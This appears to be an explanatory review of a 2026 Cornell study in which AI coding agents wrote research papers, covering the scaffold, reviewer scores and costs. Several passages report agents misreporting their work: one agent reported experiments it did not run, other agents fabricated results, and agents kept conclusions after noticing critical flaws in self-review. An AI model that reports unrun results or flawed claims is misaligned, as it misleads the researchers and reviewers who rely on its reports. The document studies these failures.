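# "How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?": what the 2026 Cornell study tested, found and left open

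## What is auto-research, and what did this paper ask?

Auto-research is research in which an AI system chooses the question, runs the experiments and writes the paper without human help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), by Zhengxin Zhang, Ning Wang, Sainyam Galhotra and Claire Cardie of Cornell University, tested three commercial AI agents on 13 computer science topics. Each agent wrote three papers on every topic, for a total of 117. An AI reviewer that read only the text rated the best agent's papers about level with the average human submission to a leading conference. Ratings fell when reviewers could also open the code and logs, and the researchers concluded that none of the papers was good enough for a top conference, mainly because the experiments were weak.

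The first version of the study dates from 18 May 2026 and the second from 13 October 2026. The agents ran on models from early 2026 (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5). Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the results are evidence only about that generation.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. An agent is a model plus software that runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model produces its next step based on that output. An agent can search the web, write a program, read the error message if the program crashes and try again, for hours if necessary.

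The instructions, tools and checks around the model are called a scaffold, or harness, though people use both words loosely. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, grew out of a question from a researcher who had heard many conflicting explanations of the two words at one conference.

The Cornell study uses two layers of scaffold. The first is the product that wraps each model, which is Claude Code for Anthropic, Codex for OpenAI and Kimi Code for Moonshot AI. Zhang and colleagues add a second, much thinner layer called ResearchArena, which gives the agent a topic and short guidelines for each stage of research and leaves the rest to the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and its scaffold together. Each model in the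 study ran in its own maker's product, so if Kimi Code wrote worse papers than Codex, the cause may be the model, the product, or how well either worked with ResearchArena, and the study's design cannot separate these.

### From idea to machine learning paper

Eight of the 13 topics are in machine learning, where a typical paper proposes a change to a method and shows by experiment that the change helps. Suppose a researcher suspects that an image classifier learns better when it sees easy pictures before hard ones. The idea is worth testing only if nobody has already published it and some result could prove it wrong.

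The researcher then needs baselines, which are existing methods to compare against. The obvious one is the same classifier trained on pictures in random order. A careful researcher also adds the best recent published method for the problem, because otherwise a gain may only mean that the baseline was weak. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent.

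If the new method wins but changed both the order of the pictures and the speed of learning, the researcher can't yet tell which change caused the improvement. To find out, the researcher runs an ablation, which means removing one component, training again and measuring how much accuracy falls. The agents had instructions to plan an ablation for every new component.

A gain can also come from luck, because training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles the data at random. A random seed is the number that fixes these draws, so fixing it lets somebody else repeat the run. Repeating the experiment with several seeds shows whether the gain is bigger than the ordinary variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues told the agents to fix a seed and told the reviewers to check for runs with different seeds.

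The last step is writing the paper, which describes the method in enough detail for an expert to rebuild it, presents the results in tables, and relates the work to earlier papers. The code, logs and result files are kept separately as artifacts. Readers normally trust that the numbers in the tables match those in the files, and much of what the study found concerns whether that trust is justified.

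### How a conference decides

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences. The study uses one of these, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), for its human comparison. ICLR suits this purpose because it publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Three to five reviewers read each submission, write down its strengths and weaknesses, and give it an overall rating. In 2025 they could choose among six values. Put in plain words, the scale that *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reprints runs as follows:

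| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The paper should clearly not get in |
| 3 | The paper falls short of the standard |
| 5 | Just short of acceptance |
| 6 | Just good enough to get in |
| 8 | A good paper that belongs at the conference |
| 10 | An outstanding paper that the conference should showcase |

The authors then see the reviews, reply to them and may revise the paper. Reviewers can change their ratings in response, and area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, use the reviews and discussion to reach a decision. The reply stage is important. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared ratings before and after it and found that about 88% of the papers ICLR accepted in 2025 had a higher average rating afterwards.

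ICLR (2025) counted 11,603 submissions to its 2025 conference and 3,704 acceptances, a rate of 32%. That rate includes papers that never reached a decision, most of which their authors had withdrawn. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) lists 4,925 rejections for the same year, so about 43% of the papers that received a decision were accepted. The average rating was 4.78 before the discussion and 5.14 after it, close to a 5, the score just below acceptance. An AI-written paper as good as the average human submission would therefore more likely than not be turned down or withdrawn.

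Reviewers also disagree a good deal. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a statistical model to five years of first-round ratings and simulated the conference, accepting the top 32% of papers by rating. They counted a paper as belonging on the list if it would rank in the top 32% on its reviewers' shared judgement, with individual differences removed. At the level of disagreement they estimated for 2025, 64.8% of the accepted papers belonged there, and a new set of reviewers would have accepted only 53.6% of the same list. For ICLR 2027, which has more than 40,000 papers under review, the figures drop to 58.5% and 47.0%. Better papers still do better in the simulation, so acceptance is useful for distinguishing a strong group of papers from a weak one, but much less so for judging a single paper near the cutoff.

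ICLR told its 2025 reviewers that they did not have to read supplementary material, which is where authors may put their code. Human papers could therefore be accepted without anyone checking their tables against the result files, whereas the Cornell study did this check on the agents' papers.

### What would make auto-research "true"?

Zhang and colleagues use the word "true" in their title and in the last sentence of their conclusion, but they never define it. They compare the agents' papers with "the acceptance bar of a top-tier venue" and treat the shortfall as how far agents still have to go. This implies a working definition of true auto-research, in which an agent does everything from the idea to the manuscript, and the manuscript is good enough for a conference like ICLR to accept.

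Acceptance at ICLR is a sensible bar, but it is less definite than it sounds. "How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?" uses a score of 6 as ICLR's threshold when discussing the reviewer that reads only the text, but its form for reviewers with access to the code sets acceptance at 8 and treats a 6 as a paper in need of revision. The study also applies ICLR's scale to all 13 topics, although papers on compilers or operating systems would normally go to other conferences. ICLR itself also changes. In 2026 it accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions (27.4%) and rejected without further review every paper in which its chairs confirmed an invented reference. Its 2025 rules also barred language models from authorship, so a person would have had to take responsibility for anything an agent wrote.

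Other researchers define the goal by who does the work. *AutoResearch AI*, a survey from May 2026, sets out five levels of autonomy.

| Level | Who directs the research | Who carries it out | Who checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, human only | People | People, with ordinary software | People |
| L1, human-led, AI-assisted | People | People, with AI help on small tasks such as literature search or drafting | People |
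| L2, human-verified, AI-executed | People set the agenda and decide what continues | AI writes code, runs analyses and may run a whole pipeline | People |
| L3, AI-led, human-assisted | AI, across large parts of the work | AI | AI in routine cases; people step in when something is uncertain or goes wrong |
| L4, AI-autonomous | AI | AI | AI; institutions may still oversee and audit |

L4 is the upper bound of this scale, which no system has reached, and current systems are working towards L3. At L2, unlike L3, people still have to check the results routinely, however long the pipeline is. The survey therefore places The AI Scientist, a well-known system that goes from an idea to a manuscript, at L2. By the same reasoning, the agents in the Cornell study would also belong at L2, because they worked through all the stages by themselves but people had to read the files to establish which results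 were real.

The numbering is not standard, so a level number means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, uses its own scale, on which The AI Scientist is L4. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), from the same month, uses six levels, 0 to 5, to describe how much people intervene, and cautions that the levels alone do not measure scientific merit.

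The caveat about merit seems more important, because a paper's quality doesn't show how independently the agent worked. An agent can write a worthless paper entirely alone, or an excellent one because a person steered it at every turn. The conference bar measures the quality of one paper, so an agent might get a paper into ICLR and still be a long way from L4 in *AutoResearch AI*. L4 also requires, among other things, that the system abandon weak directions on its own, keep a record of where its evidence came from, and carry a line of research forward.

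### The gap the authors saw

By early 2026 there was little doubt that AI could produce complete papers. The second version of The AI Scientist had written one that passed peer review at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference and usually easier to get into. FARS, a closed system from the company Analemma, had produced more than a hundred. (The researcher Andrej Karpathy's Auto-Research, despite its name, automates only the coding and the experiments.) Zhang and colleagues accept that AI can write papers, but object that this leaves open how good the papers are. The objection is fair, because a large output or a single acceptance is little evidence of the typical paper's quality.

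Existing benchmarks had not settled the matter either. The ones the study discusses date from 2023 to 2025 and are history by now, but the authors' way of sorting them into three kinds makes clear what they thought was missing:

- **Fixed engineering tasks** gave the agent a set problem and an objective score, as MLE-bench did with 75 competitions from the data science site Kaggle.
- **Open-ended research tasks** left the approach to the agent and required a self-contained piece of research at the end, as with the 201 tasks that MLR-Bench took from machine learning workshops.
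- **Replication tasks** had the agent reach a result that was already known, as when PaperBench set agents to rebuild 20 papers from a 2024 conference from scratch.

Somebody else chooses the question in fixed tasks and replication, and success is comparatively easy to recognise. Neither shows whether an agent can pick worthwhile problems or design experiments that would convince a sceptic. The claim that existing evaluations leave a gap is weaker for open-ended tasks, because MLR-Bench had already evaluated machine learning research from end to end. Zhang and colleagues describe their setting as complementary to MLR-Bench. They use one general-purpose agent instead of MLR-Bench's scaffold of separate modules, and they cover areas of computer science beyond machine learning.

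No answer key or leaderboard exists for a paper on a problem that the agent thought up itself, so the authors had to decide who should judge the work and how much the judge should see. They had every paper judged in three ways: an AI reviewer scored it from the manuscript alone, all three agents reviewed it with access to the code and logs, and two authors inspected it along with the artifacts and the earlier reviews.

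## How did the agents turn a topic into a paper?

In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues had each agent go from the name of a research area to a finished paper in four steps: ideation, planning, execution and writing. (Kang and Xiong (2024), in *ResearchArena*, had already used the name for an unrelated benchmark of how well language models collect and organise information.)

### Thirteen topics, 117 runs

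Each topic seed is the name of a research area. Five of the 13 seeds needed only ordinary processors (CPUs): causal learning, compiler optimization, data integration and cleaning, operating system design, and probabilistic methods. The other eight were AI for biology, computer vision, datasets and benchmarks, generative models, interpretability of learned representations, natural language processing, privacy in machine learning, and supervised representation learning. For these, the agent also had a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip researchers use to train neural networks.

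With three runs per seed, each agent wrote 39 papers. Each run had 4 CPUs and 60 GB of memory, and runs on the GPU topics also had one NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of its own memory. This is about what a good workstation offers, enough to train small models and run medium-sized ones but far too little to train a large language model. The modest hardware probably didn't limit the papers much, since Codex scored no better when it repeated the GPU topics on eight far stronger chips.

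Three runs on a topic did not always produce three different ideas. Zhang and colleagues' list of titles shows that Claude Code's second and third papers on compiler optimization are both called "ShapleyPass". Both use Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among team members, to work out how a compiler's steps affect one another. Claude Code also wrote both "Confusion-Geometric Supervised Contrastive Learning" and "Confusion-Calibrated Supervised Contrastive Learning" on supervised representation learning, and Kimi Code wrote a "Gradient-Confusion Aware" version. So the 117 papers contain somewhat fewer than 117 ideas, and an agent's average on a single topic rests on less evidence than three distinct papers would provide.

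### From a topic to a plan

Zhang and colleagues wrote six sets of guidelines, one each for machine learning, systems, databases, programming languages, theory and security. They reproduce the machine learning set in full, and the other five have the same structure. Each stage starts from the previous stage's files.

| Stage | What the agent starts from | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The topic seed and a web search | `proposal.md` (the full proposal), `idea.json` (a short structured summary) and a folder of reference papers |
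| Planning | The proposal and the summary | `plan.json`, a list of experiments with detailed steps |
| Execution | The plan | A folder under `exp/` for each experiment, with its code, settings, logs and `results.json`, plus figures |
| Writing | The proposal, the references and the result files | `paper.tex`, the manuscript in the typesetting language LaTeX |

The agent first finds and reads papers from the last six months, then from the last year or two, and finally the classics, so that it knows the current state of the field before it proposes anything. The guidelines direct it to the "Limitations" and "Future Work" sections of recent papers, and to problems on which simple baselines still do surprisingly well, which suggests the problem is still unsolved. They also recommend choosing a problem before a method, because an agent that starts with a favourite technique and looks for somewhere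 to apply it is more likely to find that the idea already exists or doesn't work.

Once the agent has a candidate idea, it must check that the idea is new. It has to search for the problem as well as for its own method, because another subfield may have the same idea under a different name. It also has to look for negative results, in case somebody has tried the idea and failed. If the idea already exists, the agent may try to improve it, combine it with something else or apply it to a new area. If none of these works, the agent starts again.

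The proposal must state a hypothesis and the results that would confirm or refute it. The agent also saves the text of its key reference papers, split into sections, with their bibliographic details. It can then consult the papers when it writes instead of relying on the model's memory, and a reviewer can check the citations against the saved text.

In the planning stage, the agent matches each claim to an experiment that could prove it wrong. If it claims that a method is faster, for example, it plans to measure running time or memory. The plan must also name specific datasets, measures of success and settings.

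The agent also has to estimate whether the plan fits its machine and its time budget. In the guidelines' example, nine 30-minute experiments run on eight GPUs in two batches and take about an hour. On the single A6000 that the agents had, the same experiments would take four and a half hours if they ran one after another. If the total is too high, the agent should cut the plan before finalising it, not halfway through the experiments.

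The guidelines are inconsistent about random seeds. The planning checklist specifies one fixed seed for the new method and all the baselines. But the model results file has room for a mean and a standard deviation, the advice on running jobs in parallel mentions runs with different seeds, and the writing guidelines require the agent to report how many seeds it used. An agent could satisfy the planning checklist with a single seed and then lose marks for it, since Zhang and colleagues later counted a single seed as one sign of an underpowered experiment. The agents made many mistakes of their own, but the instructions probably contributed to this one.

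### From a plan to a manuscript

When the experiments start, the agent first checks what hardware it has, then runs independent experiments in parallel where it can. The guidelines require it to carry out every step of the plan, and it may not drop an experiment just because a first trial looks slow. If a step can't run, for example because the GPU is out of memory, the agent must give the reason in a `SKIPPED.md` file in that step's folder. It must also report results that contradict the hypothesis, and the guidelines describe negative results with good analysis as valuable.

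Every experiment has its own folder so that a reader who doubts a number in the paper can find it in that folder's `results.json`, read the script that produced it and check in the log that the script ran.

The agent writes the paper by expanding its proposal. It starts with the method and the experiments and leaves the abstract until last. The paper should have eight to ten pages of main text and 15 to 30 references, all real publications that the agent has looked up. The most important rule is that every number in the paper "must match experiment results in exp/ exactly."

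These rules cover much of what later went wrong, including invented results, false references and missing ablations, so the agents didn't fail for lack of instructions. Some lapses are visible without reading the code. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.1 references per paper for Claude Code, 12.8 for Codex and 10.5 for Kimi Code, so Codex and Kimi Code fell below the minimum on average. Of the works Kimi Code cited, 41% dated from before 2022, although its instructions were to start with the newest papers. Its papers also averaged fewer than one figure each, although every plan was supposed to include a step for making figures.

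Zhang and colleagues call ResearchArena a minimal scaffold. It does leave most decisions to the agent, which chooses its own problem, writes its own code and decides how to organise the work within a stage. The guidelines are less minimal, running to many pages and covering details such as where a table's caption belongs. But the agent received them only as text, and until the finished paper went to the reviewers, only the agent checked whether it had followed them.

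### How the agents spent their time

Claude Code took 13.0 hours per paper on average, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. (The project's website gives 13.7, 6.9 and 4.1.) The 117 runs took about 930 hours in total, or nearly 39 days on one machine.

Experiments took up most of the agents' time, between 67% and 83% depending on the agent. Codex spent more time than the others on finding an idea, and Claude Code spent the most on writing. Self-review, which Zhang and colleagues count together with revisions, took 3 to 8% of the time. Yet they also attribute Claude Code's longest runs, some of which lasted more than 40 hours, to repeated self-review of experiments. Both can be true if the review is quick but the agent runs more experiments after a bad score, and those hours count as experiment time.

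The number of hours an agent takes is a poor measure of its effort, because it depends on how fast the company's servers produce text as well as on how much computing the experiments need. But Kimi Code planned more experiments per paper than either of the other agents and finished in less than a third of Claude Code's time, partly because it didn't run all the experiments it reported.

The agents wrote nearly all their code in Python. Zhang and colleagues report shares of 96.6% for Claude Code, 99.2% for Kimi Code and 100% for Codex, and note that the agents used Python even for operating systems, where researchers usually work in other languages. The core of an operating system is normally written in C or a similar language, so an agent that stays in Python is more likely to simulate the system, or measure it from outside, than to change it. At least two of the nine operating system papers,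 Codex's "ShadowCache" and Kimi Code's "UniSched", mention simulation in their titles.

Zhang and colleagues treat Python as the agents' own default, but their guidelines also encouraged it. The example folder layout for experiments contains a script called `run.py`, the sample commands all start Python programs, and reviewers are told to look for `.py` files as proof that source code exists. The systems guidelines may word this differently. Models also lean towards Python without such encouragement. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) had models write the first code for projects where speed matters and a language such as C, C++ or Rust would be a better choice, and Python was still the most used language in 23 of 40 cases. The models in that study are older than the ones in the Cornell study. The agents would probably have written mostly Python anyway,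 but the guidelines may partly explain a figure as high as 100%.

### The agents' marks for their own work

The agent reviewed and scored its own work at three stages, after the idea, the experiments and the paper. If the score was below a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues do not state, the agent revised the work and scored it again, for up to three rounds. The table gives the average change in score per round and, in brackets, the shares of rounds in which the score rose and fell. In the remaining rounds it stayed the same.

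| Stage | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | +2.1 (rose 100%, fell 0%) | +0.4 (rose 35%, fell 15%) | +3.0 (rose 100%, fell 0%) |
| Experiments | +2.2 (rose 88%, fell 4%) | +2.0 (rose 78%, fell 2%) | +2.2 (rose 91%, fell 0%) |
| Paper | 0.0 (rose 43%, fell 23%) | +1.5 (rose 64%, fell 7%) | +1.6 (rose 61%, fell 5%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-review works well for ideas and experiments but does little for the writing. They explain on their website that a paper can only be as good as the idea and results behind it. Their conclusion fits only Claude Code, whose paper revisions gained nothing on average. The other two agents' papers gained about a point and a half and improved in more than 60% of rounds. Codex gained much more from revising its papers than from revising its ideas.

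A bigger problem is that every number in the table is an agent's score for its own work. A rise of 3 points means that Kimi Code scored its second version of an idea higher than its first. The second version may have been better, but nobody else scored the two.

Scores would also tend to rise even if the revisions did nothing. The agent revised only work that had scored below the threshold, and some of those scores were low by chance, so a second scoring of the same text would come out higher on average. The size of this effect depends on how much the agent's scores vary from one scoring to the next. Scoring some unrevised drafts twice would have been a simple control. Zhang and colleagues could also have had the other two agents score the drafts from before and after each revision, since all three already reviewed the finished papers.

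There is also reason to expect some bias. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that when the reviewer comes from the same model family as the author, the abilities that produced the work can also be used to game the check on it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models favour their own text most clearly when they judge its general quality, and rounds of self-revision strengthen this bias. Its own test used revisions whose success could be checked against explicit instructions, and found little or no bias. If the same holds for research, the gains for experiments are more believable than the gains for ideas, because an agent can check whether a program ran or a baseline is missing, while the promise of an idea is a matter of judgement. This probably helps explain why the two perfect records in the table,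 with every round an improvement, are both for ideas.

An agent can also find a real problem during self-review and leave it in place. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight combinations of model and tool 100 research tasks each. Another agent, which they had checked against human experts, then examined all the files from the 800 runs. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent doing the research noticed a critical flaw during self-review but still reported its original conclusion. Nothing in the set-up forced it to act on what it found. Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding system could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

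ResearchArena partly does this, because a low score leads to a revision. But the agent scores its own work and gets at most three rounds. All 117 combinations of agent, topic and trial ended in a paper, so the self-review apparently never stopped a weak project for good.

### Three styles of research

The agents had the same guidelines and topics but wrote different kinds of paper. Zhang and colleagues used the titles and abstracts to sort the papers by hand into new methods, new benchmarks and empirical studies, which investigate something without proposing a new method.

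| Agent | New method | New benchmark | Empirical study | "Persona" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18 (46%) | 3 (8%) | 18 (46%) | Full-stack researcher |
| Codex | 5 (13%) | 0 | 34 (87%) | Empirical scientist |
| Kimi Code | 31 (79%) | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) | System builder |

(The website's introduction says that 33% of Claude Code's papers propose new methods, but the count of 18 out of 39 gives 46%.)

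Compiler optimization shows the difference. Codex asked whether existing signals could help schedule the steps of LLVM, a widely used compiler. It called its three papers a feasibility study, a negative study and a pilot. Kimi Code proposed LEOPARD, a system that uses machine learning to guide the compiler's search for faster versions of a program. "The Algebra of Compiler Passes", one of Claude Code's papers, examined what happens when LLVM's steps run twice or in a different order.

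The titles follow the same pattern across the other topics. Codex phrased 28% of its titles as questions, Claude Code 10% and Kimi Code none. At least ten of Codex's 39 titles contain the word "pilot" or "negative". About half of both Kimi Code's and Codex's titles contain an acronym, so the heavy use of acronyms that Zhang and colleagues see in Kimi Code does little to distinguish it from Codex.

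The papers also differ in length and content. Claude Code's average 4,023 words, with 4.8 figures and 6.0 tables. Codex's average 3,421 words and have hardly any formal mathematics, with 2.3 equations on average and no theorems. Kimi Code's are the shortest, averaging 2,461 words, but they have the most equations (4.0 on average) and some theorems and proofs. Theorems and equations can make a short paper look more rigorous than it is. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the methods Kimi Code presents as new are old ideas with new names.

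Some of the classifications are debatable. None of Codex's papers is classified as a benchmark, although it wrote "TwinBench" and "RevisionBench" for the topic of datasets and benchmarks. The second paper's title describes a failed attempt to build a benchmark, so counting it as an empirical study is defensible. Moving both papers would only lower Codex's share of empirical studies from 87% to 82%. The gap between Codex, with 34 empirical studies, and Kimi Code, with four, is far too wide to be explained by borderline cases or luck.

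"Persona" is a stronger word than the evidence supports, though. It suggests a lasting character, but Zhang and colleagues observed how three products behaved under one set of guidelines. Codex's caution may partly reflect how literally it took them. The guidelines require an agent to cut a plan that doesn't fit its budget, report negative results and claim no more than it has shown. An agent that followed these rules strictly might well write a lot of small studies with modest titles. Under guidelines that put more weight on bold ideas, Codex might have written different papers.

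### Is it the model or the tool?

Each agent paired only one model with one tool, so Codex's style could come from GPT-5.4 or from the Codex software around it. The software gives the model its own instructions and controls how the model searches the web and how much of a long session stays in the model's context. Any of these could make an agent more cautious or more ambitious.

Later experiments have separated the effect of the model from that of the tool. The closest match, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ran newer models from the same three companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code). Each model worked in Claude Code, in its own maker's tool and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The agents had 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model, and an automatic checker scored each result between 0 and 1. The three models ranked in the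 same order in every tool. The best of a model's three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between tools. The average changed a little more, with Kimi's model scoring 0.055 higher in its own tool than in Claude Code, which Li and colleagues put down to steadier results from run to run.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three tools, mostly on programming problems. They also repeated runs with the same model and tool, and found that switching tools changed the outcome on about as many tasks as repeating the run did. There were exceptions, such as OpenCode, which was 8 to 9 points behind on one model and 14 points ahead on another.

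Both studies suggest that a difference in scores usually comes from the model, and the same appears to be true of invented results. Fei and colleagues ran six of their models in the same tool, Claude Code, and the share of runs with invented results ranged from 3 in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

But a tool can change how an agent works without greatly changing how often it succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three tools on 50 programming tasks. Success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, but the amount of text the models processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each tool also had its own typical pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. Something similar could be true of research, where one tool might encourage agents to take many small, careful steps and another might encourage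 them to finish a system quickly.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent prefers empirical studies to new methods. To find out whether the styles in the Cornell study come from the model or the tool, somebody would have to run GPT-5.4 in Kimi Code and Kimi K2.5 in Codex on the same 13 topics and see which pairing produces the pilot studies.

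## How good did the papers look to a reviewer that sees only the text?

All 117 papers went to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), a free website that takes a paper as a PDF and returns a written review. SAR has no access to the code, logs or result files. Jiang and Ng, who built SAR to give authors faster feedback, write in *Tech Overview* that the idea came from a student who had one paper rejected six times in three years and waited about six months for each round of comments. Zhang and colleagues used SAR for a different and harder task, comparing papers by agents with papers by people.

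### How SAR arrives at a score

SAR converts the PDF to text and writes search queries about the paper's problem, its baselines and related techniques. It uses them to search arXiv, where computer scientists post papers, often before a conference has accepted them. It summarises the most relevant papers from the abstract or the full text, then writes its review from the original paper and these summaries.

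The score comes from a separate step. A language model marks the paper on seven dimensions: originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper relates itself to earlier work. Jiang and Ng then used linear regression on 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 to find the formula that came closest to the human ratings:

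score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Here x₁ to x₇ are the seven marks, and b₀ to b₇ are constants fitted by regression to the ratings of ICLR submissions, presumably almost all written by people. People who write clearly have often run careful experiments too, so a formula that rewards clarity may work quite well on their papers, but an agent can write a clear account of an experiment it barely ran.

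Jiang and Ng tested the formula on 147 other submissions from the same year. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Two human reviewers correlated at 0.41, and SAR correlated with a human reviewer at 0.42. Jiang and Ng conclude that SAR is approaching human-level performance. That is fair as a comparison with one reviewer, but one reviewer is a weak standard. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two individual reviewers correlate at 0.41, the average ratings of two panels of four, about the size ICLR relies on, would correlate at about 0.74.

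They also measured the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives 0.5. SAR reached 0.75 and a single human reviewer 0.84, but Jiang and Ng point out that the human reviewer has an advantage because the conference used that rating in its decision.

All these tests used ICLR papers. Jiang and Ng expect SAR to be less accurate in fields that post less of their research on arXiv, and the website shows a score only if the user names ICLR as the target conference. The agents' papers on compilers and operating systems therefore got their scores from a formula fitted to submissions to a machine learning conference.

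### Level with the average submission

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues collected SAR scores for 200 human-written submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and for 102 papers by FARS, Analemma's closed system.

| Papers | Mean SAR score | Standard deviation | Papers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | 0.59 | 100 |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 0.70 | 39 |
| ICLR 2025, weighted | 5.42 | 0.70 | 200 |
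| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | 0.75 | 100 |
| FARS | 5.06 | 0.62 | 102 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 0.85 | 39 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 0.84 | 39 |

Half of the sample had been accepted, compared with about 32% of real submissions, so a plain average would have made the typical human paper look too good. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the two groups:

0.32 × 5.59 + 0.68 × 5.34 = 1.79 + 3.63 = 5.42

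Claude Code's average of 5.45 is slightly higher, and the researchers write that it exceeds the average human submission, but the lead is too small to support that. The 68% includes withdrawn papers, whereas the sample contains only rejected ones. The human average is also 5.45 when calculated with the 43% acceptance rate among papers that received a decision.

Chance matters more than the choice of weights. With 39 papers and a standard deviation of 0.70, the 95% margin of error on Claude Code's average is about ±0.22, which gives a range of 5.23 to 5.67. That range includes the averages for both accepted and rejected human papers. SAR's scores therefore place Claude Code's papers somewhere among ICLR submissions, but don't show whether they are closer to the accepted or the rejected ones. The 1.2-point gap between Claude Code and Kimi Code is far too large to be due to chance.

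### FARS, and whether the agents were 100 times cheaper

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a much more elaborate system than ResearchArena. Analemma gave FARS nine AI research directions, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, and let it explore beyond them. Four agents work on ideas: one reads the literature and writes proposals, one summarises papers, one argues against weak ideas, and one accepts proposals or sends them back. A planning agent turns each accepted proposal into an ordered list of tasks.

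The surrounding software then passes the tasks to an experiment agent one at a time, and a separate agent must approve the approach before each task runs. Another agent links every main claim to its supporting files before any writing begins. The papers are short by design. Each tests one hypothesis, and a clear negative result counts as a success.

FARS started its public run on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). It had 160 GPUs, ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers, or one every two and a half hours.

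Claude Code's lead of 0.39 points over FARS is probably real, since it is about three times the standard error. Tang and colleagues also ran 165 of the FARS papers through SAR and got an average of 5.00, close to the 5.06 in the Cornell study. The choice of topics doesn't explain the lead, because Claude Code still averaged 5.42 on the eight machine learning topics alone. Codex averaged 5.16 on those topics, slightly ahead of FARS.

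Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that complex research systems are unnecessary. But FARS's short format may have lowered its scores from a reviewer fitted to full conference papers. Also, nobody ran FARS and ResearchArena on the same model, so Claude Code's lead could come from a better model as easily as from a better scaffold.

The claim about cost is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their 117 papers cost about $1,000, or $9 each, and that FARS cost $104,000, or $1,040 per paper, which makes their agents roughly 100 times cheaper. Their website gives $186,000 for FARS. Tang and colleagues report that same total for all 166 FARS papers, or $1,120 each, and the $104,000 was probably the bill after the first hundred. But the website shows the $186,000 next to only 102 papers, which makes FARS look more expensive per paper than it was.

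The $9 is the less reliable of the two figures. The website lists the agents' costs as $200 for Claude Code (which it describes as the price of a subscription), $200 for Codex and $100 for Kimi Code. The researchers don't break down the $1,000, but it would pay for two months of all three. A subscription is a flat fee, and a heavy user usually gets far more from it than the same money would buy at the companies' metered prices, which depend on tokens, the fragments of words in which AI companies measure text.

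FARS's cost includes about 130 million tokens per paper. Zhang and colleagues don't give a token count for their agents. If their agents used as many tokens as FARS, each paper would cost $130 even at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, and FARS would be about nine times as expensive rather than more than 100 times.

FARS's bill also includes its GPUs, and the agents' bill apparently doesn't. FARS had about 400 GPU-hours available per paper (160 GPUs for 417 hours, divided by 166 papers), while Claude Code averaged 13 hours per paper with at most one GPU. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, the GPU would add at most $13 to an average Claude Code paper, which is more than the $9 already counted but little compared with FARS's $1,120. If Analemma paid $2 an hour for all 160 GPUs throughout, the hardware cost about $133,000, most of FARS's total. The agents were almost certainly cheaper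 than FARS, but we can't tell by how much without the token counts. A good part of the difference probably comes from FARS's hardware rather than its complicated design.

### What a quarter of a point is worth

SAR scored the accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones. The human reviewers of the same 200 papers had given the accepted ones 6.54 and the rejected ones 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAR is much worse than people at telling good papers from bad.

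A small gap doesn't prove this by itself. A regression fitted to noisy ratings tends to produce scores close to the average, and a reviewer who only gave scores between 5 and 6 could still put every paper in the right order. The gap has to be compared with the spread of scores within each group. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution. The difference in score between a random accepted paper and a random rejected one has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard deviations.

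| | SAR | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 0.25 | 1.52 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | √(0.59² + 0.75²) = 0.95 | √(0.80² + 0.81²) = 1.14 |
| Gap divided by that deviation | 0.26 | 1.33 |
| Chance that the accepted paper scores higher | about 60% | about 91% |

So SAR does only a little better than chance. But the 91% makes the human reviewers look better than they are, because ICLR's area chairs used these same ratings to decide which papers to accept, which guaranteed part of the gap. The human figure is also an average over several reviewers, while SAR reviewed each paper once.

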